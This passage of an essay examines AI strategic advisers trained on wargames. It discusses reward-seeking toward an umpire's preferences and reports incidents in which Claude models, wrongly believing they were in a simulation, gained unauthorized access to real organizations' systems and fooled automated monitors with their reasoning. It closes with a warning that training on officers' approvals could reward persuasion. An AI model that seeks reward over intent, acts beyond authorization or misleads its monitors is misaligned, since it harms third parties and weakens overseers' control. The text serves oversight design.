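To see why variety might have this effect, suppose a developer runs 1,000 training games. If all of them use one scenario, a trick that works only in that scenario can earn rewards in every game, and so can the habit of working out what the umpire wants. If the developer spreads the games evenly over 100 scenarios, the trick can earn rewards in only 10 games, while the habit still works in all 1,000. Training will then strengthen the habit much more than the trick.

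Sound military judgement is also useful in every scenario. Sending scouts ahead and keeping a reserve would earn rewards in most of the 1,000 games, so variety should strengthen good general habits along with reward-seeking, but it cannot separate the two on its own. Højmark and colleagues argue that in training generally, a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as a model that does what its developers intend, so adding more situations gives training nothing to penalize.

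To separate them, organizers need exercises in which good advice differs from the advice the umpire prefers, and a way to know which advice is good. For a river crossing, they can time real engineers and correct the umpire, but they have no better source than the umpire on whether an enemy will surrender.

Varied exercises are still worth running. They remove exploits that depend on one map or one missile's hit rate. A staff can also use them to test a finished adviser without training it further, so the tests do not strengthen reward-seeking. Training on hundreds of scenarios with a single umpire is riskier, because the umpire's preferences are then the only constant, like the undetectable submarines in the two-port example. Switching among several umpires without identifying them to the adviser would make their preferences harder to exploit, unless the umpires are language models that learned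 the same preferences from similar text.

The theory is very new, and none of its evidence comes from wargames. The evidence for variety in training comes from tests with real robots, but those robots could not recognize a grader. Until someone measures both effects in the same adviser, a developer who adds scenarios should also test for reward-seeking throughout training.

### Mistaking a real situation for an exercise

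A model can also mistake a real situation for an exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

The company had reported three of the incidents in July and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding or misreading considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

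The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but something in the long task had changed how it did so.

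The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

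Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It could not identify a single cause. Biased reasoning occurred in training but did not become more common as training went on, so the incidents are weak evidence for the theory that training rewards produce such behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to real situations.

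The models in these incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time with no human turns. A strategic adviser, by contrast, normally gives its plan to a person, so a mistake about whether a crisis is real cannot launch an attack by itself. A commander would probably also reject a plan that gave up a city to gain victory points. Human review therefore removes much of the immediate danger.

Review works less well when a persuasive argument rests on a false premise. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. In July, Anthropic's staff had also relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and the company now says it should not have made such strong claims. An officer who has to approve a plan within minutes will have less chance to notice a false premise,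 such as a claim that the enemy's mobilization is only a drill.

The experiment with separate copies suggests that a staff could check the adviser's reading of the raw reports by giving them, without the plan or the earlier discussion, to an officer or a fresh copy of the model. If the new reader thinks the mobilization is real and the adviser has called it a drill, the commander knows which premise to examine first.

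Review would be less useful if developers used the officers' approvals as a training reward, because training would then favour plans that officers find convincing, including plans with faults they tend to miss. An armed force could reduce this risk by having a second group of officers review a sample of plans and keeping the second group's verdicts out of training. If the first group's approval rate rises while the second group's does not, the adviser has probably learned to persuade the first group rather than to plan better.
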